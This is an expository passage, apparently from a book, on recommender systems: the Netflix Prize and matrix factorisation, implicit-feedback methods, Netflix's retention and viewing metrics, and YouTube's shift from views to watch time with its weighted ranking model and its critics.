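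Netflix set aside each customer's last nine ratings, or fewer for customers who had rated few films. It gave the teams about a third of these ratings and kept the rest secret. Teams could see their score on one half of the secret ratings, called the quiz set. The other half, called the test set, decided the prize, so nobody could win by submitting guesses until one scored well on the quiz set.

The score was the root mean squared error (RMSE). For $n$ hidden ratings, with $r_{ui}$ the rating that customer $u$ gave film $i$ and $\hat r_{ui}$ the prediction,

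$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(u,i)} (r_{ui} - \hat r_{ui})^2}$$

RMSE squares each error, so one error of two stars counts as much as four errors of one star. Predicting each film's average rating for everybody gave an RMSE of 1.054 on the quiz set, while Cinematch had 0.9514. Thousands of teams competed for nearly three years to improve on Cinematch by 10%, which meant reaching 0.8563, a reduction of about a tenth of a star.

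BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three earlier teams, won in September 2009 with an improvement of 10.06% on the test set. A rival team had the same score but submitted its entry 20 minutes later.

### Matrix factorisation

The ratings form a table with a row for each customer and a column for each film. It has about 8.5 billion cells, and 99% of them are empty. Matrix factorisation, which became the most popular method in the contest, fills the empty cells by describing every customer and every film with a short list of numbers called factors. Koren and Bell, in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, give the basic rule as

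$$\hat r_{ui} = \mu + b_i + b_u + \mathbf{q}_i^{\top}\mathbf{p}_u$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all ratings, $b_i$ is how far film $i$'s ratings tend to be above or below that average, and $b_u$ is how far customer $u$'s ratings tend to be above or below it. The last term multiplies the film's factors $\mathbf{q}_i$ by the customer's factors $\mathbf{p}_u$ and adds up the results.

Their example is a critical viewer called Joe and the film *Titanic*. If the average rating is 3.7, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 higher than most films and Joe rates films 0.3 lower than most people, the first three terms add up to 3.9. If there are also two factors, which happen to correspond to seriousness and romance, *Titanic* might have the values (0.2, 1.0) and Joe (0.5, −0.6). The last term is then $0.2 \times 0.5 - 1.0 \times 0.6 = -0.5$, which lowers the prediction to 3.4.

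Nobody tells the program what the factors mean. It learns them by going through the known ratings one at a time, in a procedure that Simon Funk popularised in a blog post in December 2006. For each rating it computes the error $e_{ui} = r_{ui} - \hat r_{ui}$ and nudges both lists:

$$\mathbf{q}_i \leftarrow \mathbf{q}_i + \gamma\,(e_{ui}\,\mathbf{p}_u - \lambda\,\mathbf{q}_i), \qquad \mathbf{p}_u \leftarrow \mathbf{p}_u + \gamma\,(e_{ui}\,\mathbf{q}_i - \lambda\,\mathbf{p}_u)$$

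If Joe gives *Titanic* four stars, the error is 0.6. With the settings Koren and Bell used ($\gamma = 0.005$, $\lambda = 0.02$), the film's romance number drops by about 0.002, because Joe dislikes romance but enjoyed the film. The program also adjusts $b_i$ and $b_u$ in the same way. After many passes over the data, films that appeal to the same people end up with similar numbers.

The $\lambda$ terms pull every learned number towards zero. With 200 factors, the model learns about 100 million numbers from about 100 million ratings, so without these terms it could memorise the ratings and predict new ones badly.

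People can often make sense of the factors afterwards. The first factor that Koren and colleagues found in the Netflix data had lowbrow comedies and horror films at one end and serious films with strong female leads at the other. The second ran from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones, and *The Wizard of Oz* was in the middle of both.

### What people chose to rate

Each row of the Netflix data recorded a score, but also the fact that a customer had bothered to rate that film. SVD++, an extension of matrix factorisation, uses this second piece of information. It gives every film another list of numbers, $\mathbf{y}_j$, and adds these up over $R(u)$, the set of films that customer $u$ has rated:

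$$\hat r_{ui} = \mu + b_i + b_u + \mathbf{q}_i^{\top}\Big(\mathbf{p}_u + |R(u)|^{-1/2}\sum_{j \in R(u)} \mathbf{y}_j\Big)$$

The sum leaves out the customer's scores. If she has rated nine war films, she contributes the same nine lists whether she loved or hated them, and the program divides their total by three, the square root of nine, to keep it on a similar scale for heavy and light raters. A third model, timeSVD++, also allows for day-to-day changes in a customer's tastes and how generously she rates.

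| Model | RMSE with 10 factors | RMSE with 200 factors |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.9140 | 0.9009 |
| SVD++ | 0.9131 | 0.8911 |
| timeSVD++ | 0.8971 | 0.8799 |

With 200 factors, SVD++ lowers prediction error by about 0.01 by using a signal that the contest's rules didn't mention, which films each person rated. That is roughly a tenth of the improvement the prize required. The signal helps because people don't rate films at random. They choose which films to watch, and then which of those to rate. Netflix also had its rental history, a better signal of the same kind, but outsiders didn't.

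The Pragmatic Theory team noticed that knowing how many films a customer rated on the same day helps predict their ratings. Koren (2009), in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, added that count to a simple model with no factors, which means it did not represent what sorts of film a customer likes. The RMSE dropped from 0.9555 to 0.9278, well below Cinematch's 0.9514.

Koren hypothesized that people who rate dozens of films in one sitting do so from memory, long after watching them. They would remember the films they loved and the ones they use as bad examples, and forget the rest. A popular film that some people love and others find dull would then get high scores on such days, because the bored viewers wouldn't rate it. If he was right, he thought, the effect was noise to remove before recommending anything. Most of the benefit of accounting for it disappeared once the model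 included people's tastes. Still, a fair amount of what the contestants learned to predict was how people use a ratings page.

Ratings are also an unreliable measure of opinion, because people give different scores to the same film at different times. This limits how accurately any system can predict them. In *Big & Personal*, a 2013 account of Netflix's methods, Amatriain says that this limit was fairly close to the accuracy needed to win the Netflix Prize, which may explain why the last small improvements took so much work.

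### A lower error can give a worse list

A customer who opens a website sees a list of films and cares about which ones are at the top. Suppose she would give film A 4.0 stars and film B 3.8.

| | Film A | Film B | RMSE | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ratings | 4.0 | 3.8 | | A |
| First model | 3.85 | 3.95 | 0.15 | B |
| Second model | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | A |

The first model would win a contest judged on RMSE, but the second would give her the better recommendation because its error is the same for both films and so doesn't change their order.

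This mattered in practice because many of the contest's gains came from modelling that kind of error. A customer's generosity $b_u$ is the same for every film on her list, so estimating it better reduces the RMSE without changing the order of the films. In Koren and Bell's simplest model, allowing for slow changes in generosity and for good and bad days cut the RMSE from 0.9771 to 0.9605, more than a sixth of the improvement needed to win the prize. These corrections do help the ranking indirectly, because the program can learn a customer's tastes more accurately once it has separated them from her moods.

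The example with two films is also an extreme case. Koren and Bell point to evidence that small improvements in RMSE can noticeably improve the top few recommendations, and there is no reason to think the winning methods ranked films worse than Cinematch. Netflix chose RMSE because it was easy to measure, and it was a reasonable stand-in for the quality of recommendations.

A second limitation of the test data was that every hidden rating was for a film the customer had chosen to watch and rate. A recommender mostly has to judge films the customer hasn't chosen, and the test data had no ratings for those. Yahoo's logs similarly lacked data on stories that the old policy didn't show, but at Netflix the customers did most of the selecting.

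### What became of the winning algorithms

The team that won the first annual Progress Prize in 2007 improved on Cinematch by 8.43%. It combined 107 algorithms and reported more than 2,000 hours of work. Netflix looked at the two best algorithms, which were matrix factorisation, with an RMSE of 0.8914, and a restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network, with an RMSE of 0.8990. A simple blend of the two had an RMSE of 0.88, an improvement of about 7.5% over Cinematch. The other 105 algorithms together added less than one percentage point.

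Netflix had to solve two problems before it could use even these two algorithms. The researchers had built them for 100 million ratings, while Netflix had more than 5 billion, and the algorithms couldn't adapt as members added new ratings. Netflix put both into production, where they were still running in 2013. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote in 2015 that the company still predicted ratings with algorithms that came out of the competition.

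The final entry, which won the million dollars, blended hundreds of models. Netflix tested some of the entry's new methods and decided that the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work. Amatriain adds that by then the company had moved on from pure rating prediction. Netflix therefore used most of the earlier gains in accuracy but not the last 1.5 percentage points, so the familiar story that it never used the winning algorithm is only partly true.

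Netflix stopped using star ratings as the target and made the predicted rating one input among many. Amatriain describes the basic ranking as a weighted sum of a film's popularity and the member's predicted rating, with weights learned from historical examples. Netflix added many other inputs, such as searches, time of day and what a member had scrolled past, and some of them improved the ranking a great deal.

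Netflix also planned to drop ratings from its contest. It announced a sequel in which teams would use customers' ages, postcodes and past film choices to predict which films those customers would like. It cancelled the sequel in March 2010, after a lawsuit and questions from the Federal Trade Commission about customers' privacy.

### Learning from viewing alone

Viewing records have no equivalent of the low scores in star ratings. Hu, Koren and Volinsky, three members of the research community around the Netflix Prize, had already developed a method for such data in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008). They used records from about 300,000 television set-top boxes, unconnected to Netflix, because they were building a recommender for a digital television service that couldn't ask its viewers for ratings.

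"Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets" (2008) describes four ways in which behaviour differs from ratings. Behaviour contains no clear dislikes, since a viewer who skipped a programme may never have heard of it. It is noisy, because the television may be on while the viewer sleeps. More viewing doesn't necessarily mean stronger liking, as someone may watch her favourite film once and a series she merely likes every week. It is also hard to define a correct prediction.

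Their solution was to split each observation into two numbers. Let $r_{ui}$ be how much of programme $i$ viewer $u$ watched, so that 0.7 means 70% of it and 2 means twice through. The preference $p_{ui}$ is 1 if $r_{ui}$ is above zero and 0 if not. The confidence in that preference is

$$c_{ui} = 1 + \alpha\, r_{ui}$$

and $\alpha = 40$ worked well. Someone who watched 70% of a programme has a preference of 1 with a confidence of 29, and someone who watched it twice has a preference of 1 with a confidence of 81. If she never watched it, the preference is 0, but with a confidence of only 1.

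The method then finds factors $\mathbf{x}_u$ for viewers and $\mathbf{y}_i$ for programmes that minimise

$$\sum_{u,i} c_{ui}\,(p_{ui} - \mathbf{x}_u^{\top}\mathbf{y}_i)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_u \|\mathbf{x}_u\|^2 + \sum_i \|\mathbf{y}_i\|^2\Big)$$

This loss resembles the one for star ratings, but it sums over every pair of viewer and programme, including pairs with no viewing. Without those pairs, it would look as if everybody liked everything.

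The weights let the method recommend programmes the viewer hasn't watched. If the model predicts 0.5 for a programme she watched twice, the penalty is $81 \times 0.25$, or about 20. If it predicts 0.5 for one she never watched, the penalty is 0.25. The model can therefore predict, with little penalty, that she would like an unwatched programme when people with similar habits watched it. The recommendations are the unwatched programmes with the highest predictions, which are the ones where the model's predictions differ most from its training data.

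The sum has about 5 billion terms, too many to go through one by one. But with the programmes' factors held fixed, each viewer's factors have an exact solution, found by a weighted version of the ridge regression that LinUCB runs for each story. Every viewer-programme pair has a confidence of at least 1, so the algorithm computes the part of the calculation common to all viewers once, then corrects it for the few programmes each viewer watched. It alternates between solving for viewers and solving for programmes, usually for about ten rounds.

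The researchers trained the model on four weeks of viewing and tested it on the following week. For each viewer, they removed from the test week any programmes she had watched in the first four, because people watch the same things every week and those are easy to predict. They then checked where the remaining programmes she watched came in the model's ranking, with 0% as the top and 100% as the bottom.

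| Method | Average position of what people watched |
|---|---|
| Random order | 50% |
| Most popular first | 16.46% |
| Factors fitted to raw viewing amounts (100 factors) | 13.40% |
| Similar programmes | 10.74% |
| Factors fitted to watched or not, without confidence (100 factors) | 10.49% |
| Full method (100 factors) | 8.56% |
| Full method (200 factors) | 8.35% |

The third row matters most for training on time spent. Treating the amount of viewing as a rating, so that more minutes meant a stronger preference, did worse than a simple method based on similar programmes. Using the amount only as a measure of confidence did much better.

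Cleaning the data also required guesses about what people meant by what they did. Some boxes had recorded the same programme for hours every day, so the researchers used a logarithm to keep such totals from dominating. They also assumed that a viewer who stays on a channel gradually loses interest in what is on, so their formula gives the third programme after a change of channel half the usual weight and the fifth about 2%.

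Hu and colleagues acknowledged that their test measured whether the model could predict what people would watch anyway, while a recommender is supposed to find things people would otherwise have missed. They couldn't see how to test for that without studying users in depth and surveying them.

### What streaming changed

Once Netflix streamed films, it could tell that a member had watched one without waiting for a rating. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe the data it could now record, including what each member watched, on which device, at what time, how intensively, and where on the site she had found it. Netflix also logged the titles it had shown her that she hadn't played. Those records partly supply the dislikes that the television data lacked, though a member may also skip a film because she plans to watch it later.

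In 2013 Netflix had several billion ratings and was still getting millions more every day. But by 2015 its 65 million members were streaming more than 100 million hours a day. That was probably tens of hours of viewing for each new rating, and it came from all members, not just those who rated titles.

Streaming also changed what a recommendation had to do. A member renting a DVD could take her time choosing, since the disc would take days to arrive anyway. According to Netflix's consumer research, a typical streaming member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of choosing, when she has looked at 10 to 20 titles. Including a film that she would give five stars but isn't in the mood for tonight wastes one of those titles.

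### How Netflix decides what to ship

Netflix's launch metrics are retention (whether members keep their subscriptions) and hours of viewing. Its A/B tests usually run for two to six months. Randomising individual visits, as Yahoo did for its test data, would measure clicks more precisely, but Netflix keeps each member on the same version throughout because otherwise it couldn't tell which version had made somebody cancel.

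Retention is the metric closest to Netflix's revenue, but it was hard to improve because only a few percent of members cancelled each month. A product change had to be very good to shift retention by 0.1 percentage points. Detecting a difference that small takes about 2 million members in each test group if half the members are still subscribed when the test ends. Viewing hours respond more readily to product changes, and Netflix had found that changes that raise hours tend to raise retention too, so it used hours as a stand-in for retention.

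Several times a year, a change Netflix tested improved every measure. More often, a change raised total viewing without a measurable effect on retention, or raised use of one row on the page at the expense of another. Sometimes retention rose but viewing didn't. Netflix treated those results as probable flukes and reran the tests, and the retention gains usually didn't repeat.

Long tests are too slow to choose among hundreds of settings, so engineers first used past data. They might train 100 variants of a ranking algorithm on data up to two days earlier, have each one rank the catalogue for a sample of members, and see how high it placed what those members had played since. A variant might score one if it put the film a member played in first place, and a quarter if it put it fourth.

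Gomez-Uribe and Hunt write that these offline tests predicted the results of live tests less well than they wanted. Members could only play what the existing algorithm had shown them, so a very different algorithm would look bad even if it was better. Inverse propensity scoring could not easily fix this because it needs some randomness in the recommendations, and in 2015 Netflix still listed finding good ways to add randomness among its unsolved problems. Most of its models also didn't account for the system having chosen what people saw, so a film that did well was recommended more and then did even better.

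### The case for trusting what people watch

Economists call it revealed preference when they infer what people want from what they choose. Netflix's version of the argument is stronger than the one for counting clicks, because a click takes almost no effort, while a film takes an evening and the subscription costs money every month. Netflix made cancelling easy, and subscriptions were its only income in 2015, so members who found the service a waste of time could leave and the company would lose revenue. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt conclude that maximising revenue through changes to the product is fairly equivalent to maximising the value members get from it.

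They add that opinions are a bad guide even when they are sincere. Customers ask for as much choice as possible and thorough tools to search it, but according to the paper, what works is a few compelling choices, simply presented. Staff opinions are no better a guide. The paper shows two lists of titles similar to the political drama *House of Cards*. People tend to prefer the one that includes the original British series and looks more relevant, but the other, which leans more on popular titles, won the A/B test. In another case, one of the two men couldn't tell which of two rankings that Netflix's algorithms had made for him was better.

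If members can't tell which list of recommendations suits them better, a paid rater is unlikely to know either. Raters can judge search results by following written instructions, but no instructions could tell them which film a stranger will enjoy on a given night. Star ratings also describe past viewing, and often reflect how members would like to see themselves. A member can honestly give five stars to a documentary about famine and still watch sitcoms all week, but a service that recommends only documentaries will probably lose her.

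The tests ran long enough to answer the most common objection to using behavioural data, that it rewards tricks. A misleading picture might get someone to start a film, but it is much less likely to keep her subscribed for half a year. Netflix estimated that personalisation and recommendations together saved it more than $1 billion a year by preventing cancellations, but it didn't publish the calculation.

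### Where the argument is weaker

In the *House of Cards* example, people judged which list was more relevant, while the test measured viewing, so which list was better depends on what "better" means. The example is good evidence that relevance is a poor predictor of viewing. But nobody was asked after watching whether their time had been well spent, and the paper doesn't compare its metrics with that kind of deliberate judgment.

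The argument for using viewing data depends mostly on subscribers' ability to cancel, but Netflix made most of its decisions without seeing a measurable change in retention. More of its launches raised viewing than measurably raised retention. Where only viewing measurably rose, the case for the launch rests on a correlation between hours watched and retention. That correlation held across the changes Netflix had tried, but it might not hold for a change that raises viewing by making it harder to stop. Viewing at Netflix is still more closely linked to a paying customer's decision than it is at YouTube, which sells advertising and chose watch time as its measure.

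Hours are also a crude unit because a film lasts about two hours and a long series can last 60. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt acknowledge that counting hours therefore gives far too much credit to series. Hu and colleagues had warned against this mistake of treating a larger number as a stronger preference. Counting the different titles that members discover probably overcorrects in favour of films.

Other measures were worse, such as how long members took to start a film. Netflix could measure that time precisely but couldn't tell whether a shorter time was good. It could mean that the choices had improved, or that the page described the films too vaguely for people to rule any out. Netflix used retention to judge whether a change in behaviour was good.

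Retention, however, is a crude measure of how well recommendations serve a single member. She may stay because she loves one series, even if she regrets most of what she watches from the home page, or because she forgot to cancel. Failed payments, which have nothing to do with recommendations, caused much of the monthly loss of subscribers. A household may share one profile, so that the record mixes the parents' thrillers with a cartoon that a child has watched 30 times. A six-month test may also be too short to detect a slow decline in how people feel about the service.

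Stars would not necessarily have done better as a launch metric, since only a minority of members rate and their scores depend on mood and memory. But Netflix compared viewing behaviour with only two alternatives, casual ratings and staff intuition, and the evidence favours behaviour over those. The published case for viewing data doesn't cover a third alternative that Hu and colleagues had named, which was to question viewers carefully.

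Netflix still asked people about their tastes when it had no viewing data for them. New members had no history and were the most likely to cancel, so the sign-up process asked them to pick some titles they liked from a set that an algorithm had chosen. All of the company's algorithms used the answers as inputs.

### Thumbs instead of stars

By 2015 Netflix was using star ratings differently than it had in the contest. It displayed a predicted rating beside a title, along with awards, cast and a synopsis, to help members decide what to watch. The rating was a prediction for that member, but it was easy to mistake for an average score because it looked like the ones on shopping sites.

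In April 2017 Netflix replaced its five-star ratings with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, and its predicted rating with a percentage match. Todd Yellin, the vice-president in charge of the product, told reporters that members in a test had given 200% more ratings with thumbs than with stars. He also repeated the company's view that what people do is better evidence than what they say. Netflix could rely mainly on viewing data and still benefit from more ratings, because ratings are a more useful supplement when more members provide them.

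A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is still a casual rating. It takes less effort than choosing between three stars and four, a choice Usenet readers had avoided 20 years earlier, and it removes some of the inconsistency in how people use a scale. But it doesn't distinguish a film someone enjoyed from one she would recommend to all her friends. In 2022 Netflix added a double thumbs-up to restore some of that distinction.

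## Why did YouTube replace views with watch time?

Unlike Netflix in its DVD years, YouTube could see which videos people opened, and until 2012 it designed its suggestions and search to maximize views. A view is close to a click, since it mostly records that somebody opened a video. In March 2012 YouTube began to choose suggestions by how long people would watch. Both views and watch time are implicit signals, and viewers' opinions played no part in the change.

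### What ranking by views rewarded

Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011. Engineers had applied machine learning to the suggestions to maximise clicks, and views surged. But the team found that many viewers hopped quickly from one video to the next and didn't finish the longer ones, as Goodrow explained in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015).

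In a 2021 post on YouTube's blog, he gave the example of a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. She clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail suggest match footage, but finds somebody in a bedroom talking about the match. If she opens four videos like this before she finds the footage, YouTube records five views. If the first suggestion had been right, it would have recorded one. A system that maximises views will therefore learn to prefer the worse suggestions.

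Uploaders made the problem worse. Yahoo's editors had approved every story its bandits could show, but anyone could upload a video to YouTube. Popular uploaders earned advertising money from their views, so they had reason to learn which titles and thumbnails got clicks. In August 2012 YouTube published a post for these uploaders, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, which conceded that search and suggestions had favoured videos that attracted clicks, for example with thumbnails showing cleavage, over videos that kept people watching. Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* identifies the author as Eric Meyerson, YouTube's head of creator marketing communications, so the post is a public justification of the change as well as a description.

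### What YouTube changed

Goodrow had emailed YouTube's leaders in September 2011 to propose that, other things being equal, they should aim to increase watch time. It took him six months to win the argument, according to *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, a critical essay that summarises the account in John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*. YouTube switched to watch time on 15 March 2012.

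From then on, YouTube chose suggestions to increase the total time a viewer would spend on the site, including time spent on videos after the suggested one. Suppose people watch a cooking video for five minutes and then leave, but watch a film trailer for two minutes and then spend ten more on other videos. The trailer would count for 12 minutes and the cooking video for 5.

Some creators had started shortening their videos so that more viewers would reach the end. YouTube told them this wouldn't help, because it was counting what a video added to the whole viewing session. It said longer videos wouldn't necessarily help either, since people stop watching a comedy sketch that drags.

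Daily views fell by about 20% within a day of the switch, so there is little doubt that it caused the drop. Goodrow saw from the site's statistics that as many people were visiting as before, and that they were watching for longer. If views fell by a fifth while total viewing time rose, the average view must have become at least 25% longer. Business Insider repeated an Adweek figure that average watch time had grown from one minute to four in the year to May 2012, but too much else changed over that year for the figure to measure the effect of the switch.

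On 12 October YouTube (2012) announced that it was adjusting search in the same way. It wrote that viewers in its experiments had again clicked less and watched more, and that it had just added reports of time watched to the statistics creators could see.

### Resistance and the billion-hour goal

Some executives and video creators objected to the change, according to a *Wall Street Journal* passage quoted in ClickZ's *YouTube is "on pace to eclipse TV" thanks to savvy algorithm use*. Goodrow said the mood inside the company was close to panic, and that he had alternated between pride and alarm himself until the watch-time figures came in. Creators called to say that something on YouTube must be broken. One, who had quit his job to make videos that Goodrow considered misleading, said he could no longer pay his mortgage.

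YouTube also had a commercial reason to make the change. The longer people watch a video or stay on the site, the more advertisements YouTube can show them. The August post gave both reasons, that more watching was a sign of happier viewers and that it would bring in more revenue for YouTube's partners. Since both reasons favored the change, we can't tell from the decision how much each one counted.

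In the autumn of 2012 Salar Kamangar, then YouTube's chief executive, and his deputies set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. The Information reported that this was ten times the existing level. YouTube's August post put viewing at over 4 billion hours a month, or about 130 million a day, so the increase may have been nearer eightfold. The Information also reported that managers told employees the goal mattered more than any other measure, including revenue. MediaPost's *YouTube Serves Up A Billion Hours Of Video A Day* reported that optimistic forecasts at the time put viewing at 400 million hours a day by the deadline.

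YouTube reached its goal of a billion hours of watch time a day in October 2016. Goodrow announced this in *You know what's cool?* (2017) and repeated the original reasoning, that time spent was a better guide than views to whether someone had really enjoyed a video. People now watch more than a billion hours a day on television sets alone, Mohan wrote in *From the YouTube CEO*, which set out his plans for 2025.

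It is hard to say how much of this growth came from the new measure. Google also installed the YouTube app on Android phones and put YouTube videos into its search results, and by 2017 people were uploading 400 hours of video a minute. But the goal shows how widely YouTube used watch time within the company. According to *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019), YouTube uses such company-wide measures to guide most of its business and technical decisions, including staff pay and the design of the recommendation system.

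### The ranking model

By 2016 YouTube had rebuilt its recommendations on neural networks. Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016) describe the two-stage system in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*. The first network cuts millions of videos down to a few hundred that might suit the viewer. The second scores those in more detail, and the site shows the highest-scoring ones.

The ranking network learns from records of past showings, which include whether the viewer clicked and, if so, how long they watched. Most showings lead to no viewing, but a few lead to hours of it. If a model were trained to predict minutes directly with ordinary regression, those few would dominate the training because the regression squares its errors.

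Covington and colleagues adapted logistic regression, the standard method for predicting clicks, by changing how much each showing of a video counts. An ordinary click model counts every showing once, but theirs counts a clicked showing in proportion to the minutes watched and an unclicked showing once.

We can work out what such a model learns from a set of $N$ showings that look identical to it. Suppose $k$ of them led to clicks, with watch times $T_1, \dots, T_k$. The model has to give all of them the same probability $p$, and training chooses the $p$ that minimises

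$$-\sum_{i=1}^{k} T_i \log p \;-\; (N-k)\log(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero and rearranging gives the odds, which are the probability of a click divided by the probability of no click:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\sum_{i} T_i}{N-k}$$

The numerator of this fraction is the total number of minutes watched. Dividing it by $N$ would give the average number of minutes per showing, $E[T]$, counting unclicked showings as zero. The denominator is $N-k$, so the odds are slightly higher. With a click-through rate of $P = k/N$, the odds equal $E[T]/(1-P)$, or roughly $E[T](1+P)$, which is close to the expected watch time when few showings lead to a click. Logistic regression computes the logarithm of the odds, so at serving time the system only has to take the exponential of the network's output to estimate the expected watch time.

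The table compares two videos that YouTube has each shown 1,000 times.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 20 | 60 |
| Average minutes per click | 5 | 0.5 |
| Click-through rate | 2% | 6% |
| Total minutes watched | 100 | 30 |
| Learned odds | 100 / 980 = 0.102 | 30 / 940 = 0.032 |
| Actual minutes per showing | 0.100 | 0.030 |

Ranking by click-through rate scores B three times as high as A, while the weighted model scores A about three times as high as B. The weighted model's odds are within 7% of the true minutes watched per showing.

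The approximation gets worse as clicks become more common. Suppose 400 of 1,000 showings of a video lead to clicks, and each viewer watches for one minute. The odds are 400/600, or 0.67, but the true figure is 0.40 minutes per showing. A second video with 50 clicks from 1,000 showings, each watched for ten minutes, has odds of 500/950, or 0.53, against a true 0.50. The model would wrongly rank the first video higher. Adding each clicked showing to the data a second time, as an unclicked one, would remove the error, because the denominator would then be $N$. YouTube's researchers did not need this correction because only a small share of their showings led to clicks.

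Hu and colleagues had also used the amount of viewing as a weight, but their model predicted a preference between 0 and 1. YouTube's model takes the odds, which turns the weights back into minutes, so it predicts viewing time.

### What the experiments found

Covington and colleagues tested the ranking network on pairs of videos shown to one person on the same page, one clicked and one not. If the network scored the unclicked video higher, they counted the time the person had spent watching the clicked one as mispredicted. The loss is the mispredicted share of total watch time, so random scores would give a loss of about 50%.

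The network with no hidden layers, which is a logistic regression, had a loss of 41.6%. One hidden layer of 1,024 units reduced the loss to 35.8%, and three layers reduced it to 34.6%. When the researchers trained the three-layer network to predict clicks, by weighting clicked and unclicked showings equally, the loss rose by 4.1%. If that figure is in percentage points, training on clicks reversed more than half of the improvement from adding hidden layers.

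This test favours the model trained on watch time because it measures loss in minutes. It shows that clicks are a poor substitute when the goal is watch time, but it can't show that watch time is the right goal. The researchers decided what to ship through live A/B tests that tracked click-through rate, watch time and other measures of engagement, because live results didn't always agree with offline ones. Past viewing was also a main input to the model. YouTube therefore used viewers' behaviour as input, training target, offline metric and launch metric.

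The ranking network's target was narrower than the aim YouTube had announced in 2012. YouTube weighted each click by the time the viewer spent on that video and did not count the videos that followed. Only live tests could capture any effect on the rest of the session, and the team used their results to keep adjusting the ranking formula.

### Why the researchers chose watches over thumbs and surveys

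In 2016 YouTube had explicit feedback from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and from surveys on the site. But Covington and colleagues trained the first network, which finds candidate videos, on watches, and counted a completed video as a positive example. They explained that YouTube had orders of magnitude more viewing data than explicit feedback, and hardly any explicit feedback for obscure videos. A video that 500 people have watched may have only a handful of thumbs, too few for the network to predict who else might like it.

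Covington and colleagues argued for training on watches because a system that covers millions of videos needs a signal that exists for most of them. Unlike Netflix, they didn't claim that what people watch is better evidence of their tastes than what they say. They called the viewing data noisy and wrote that they rarely learn whether a viewer was satisfied. The need for a signal on most videos is a strong reason to train on watches, but a weak reason to also judge the system by them, since a company can judge a system on a much smaller sample than it needs to train one.

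They also took the same number of training examples from each user, so that a small group of very heavy viewers wouldn't dominate. And they trained on all YouTube watches, including those on other websites, instead of only the ones that came from YouTube's own recommendations. Otherwise the system would have learned mainly from its own earlier choices, making it hard for new videos to surface. Including all watches eases the problem of partial feedback without random exploration, though it doesn't show how a viewer would have responded to a video she never came across.

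### Yahoo's move from clicks to reading time

Yahoo made a similar change to its news recommendations. In *Beyond Clicks* (2014), Yi, Hong and colleagues proposed using dwell time, the time a reader spends on an article, to estimate how relevant the article was to her. Covington and colleagues cited both this paper and YouTube's August 2012 post for the claim that time captures engagement better than clicks do.

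Reading time is harder to measure than viewing time. A server records when a reader requests a page, but not whether she leaves it open without reading. Yahoo's researchers therefore combined server logs with records from the reader's browser. They also adjusted for differences in typical reading time between devices and between kinds of article. If a typical visit lasts 30 seconds on a phone and 60 seconds on a desktop, then 45 seconds is long for a phone and short for a desktop. Models that ranked stories using the adjusted times performed competitively in offline tests and with live traffic.

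YouTube's ranking model used minutes watched without adjusting for video length, which can favor long videos. Suppose that out of 1,000 showings, 60 people click on a three-minute song and all of them play it to the end, for a total of 180 minutes. Another 40 people click on a 40-minute lecture and give up after six minutes on average, for a total of 240. Ranking by total minutes puts the lecture first, even though everyone who chose the song finished it and most of the lecture's viewers probably didn't like it much. Ranking by the fraction watched would put the song first, but it would also favor almost any very short clip. Counting hours gave long series the same advantage at Netflix.

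Web search had the same difficulty. A common rule treated searchers as satisfied with a result if they clicked on it and stayed on the page for at least 30 seconds. Kim, Awadallah and colleagues (2014) describe this rule in *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* and argue against using a single threshold. In one of their examples, a searcher spent 55 seconds on a difficult page about abdominal aortic aneurysms and was dissatisfied, while another spent 19 seconds on an easy page about what to serve with chicken parmesan and was satisfied.

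### Does more watching mean happier viewers?

YouTube argued in 2012 that people who watch more are happier with what they have found. This is a reasonable argument. A viewer clicks before she has seen the video, so a thumbnail can mislead her, but once she is watching she can stop at any second. Five minutes of viewing is therefore much better evidence than a click that she found what she wanted. All five of the Wimbledon fan's views look like successes if we count clicks, but only one does if we count minutes.

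In March 2012, YouTube's views fell while viewing time rose and the number of visitors held steady. We would expect this if misleading videos had been wasting people's clicks, but also if YouTube had simply become harder to leave. YouTube's figures for views, visitors and minutes don't distinguish between these explanations.

Goodrow himself later wrote that "not all watchtime is equal". He had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. Viewers can regret time they chose to spend watching. Cancellations gave Netflix a slow check on whether viewers were satisfied, but most YouTube viewers had no subscription to cancel.

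Watch time also undervalues videos that solve a problem quickly. Someone who learns how to reset a boiler in 40 seconds has got what she came for, but adds less than a minute of watch time. Conversely, a long repair video can lead the system to recommend boiler videos every day to someone who needed only one. According to ClickZ, YouTube adjusted its algorithms to recognise such "single-use videos", including how-to videos and ones about medical conditions.

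Bergen and Shaw reported a more serious objection from critics inside and outside the company, who said that the focus on watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences* blames the billion-hour goal for drawing young people towards the far right, but its evidence is mostly individual viewers' stories, which can't show how common such cases were or whether a different target would have prevented them. Goodrow replied in 2021 that recent independent studies had found that people's political viewing on YouTube reflected their own preferences.

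Total watch time over two and a half months was 0.5% higher when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid videos than when it didn't. If the ranking system had been maximising total watch time, restricting its choices should have lowered the total. The increase was small, and the figure comes from YouTube, which was defending itself, but it suggests that such videos did well when they were shown but reduced viewing later, perhaps because people came back less often. The critics could then be right that the system favoured such videos, even if YouTube is also right that it didn't profit from them over a longer period. In that case, part of the problem was that the system predicted viewing over too short a period, which a longer test on watch time can detect.

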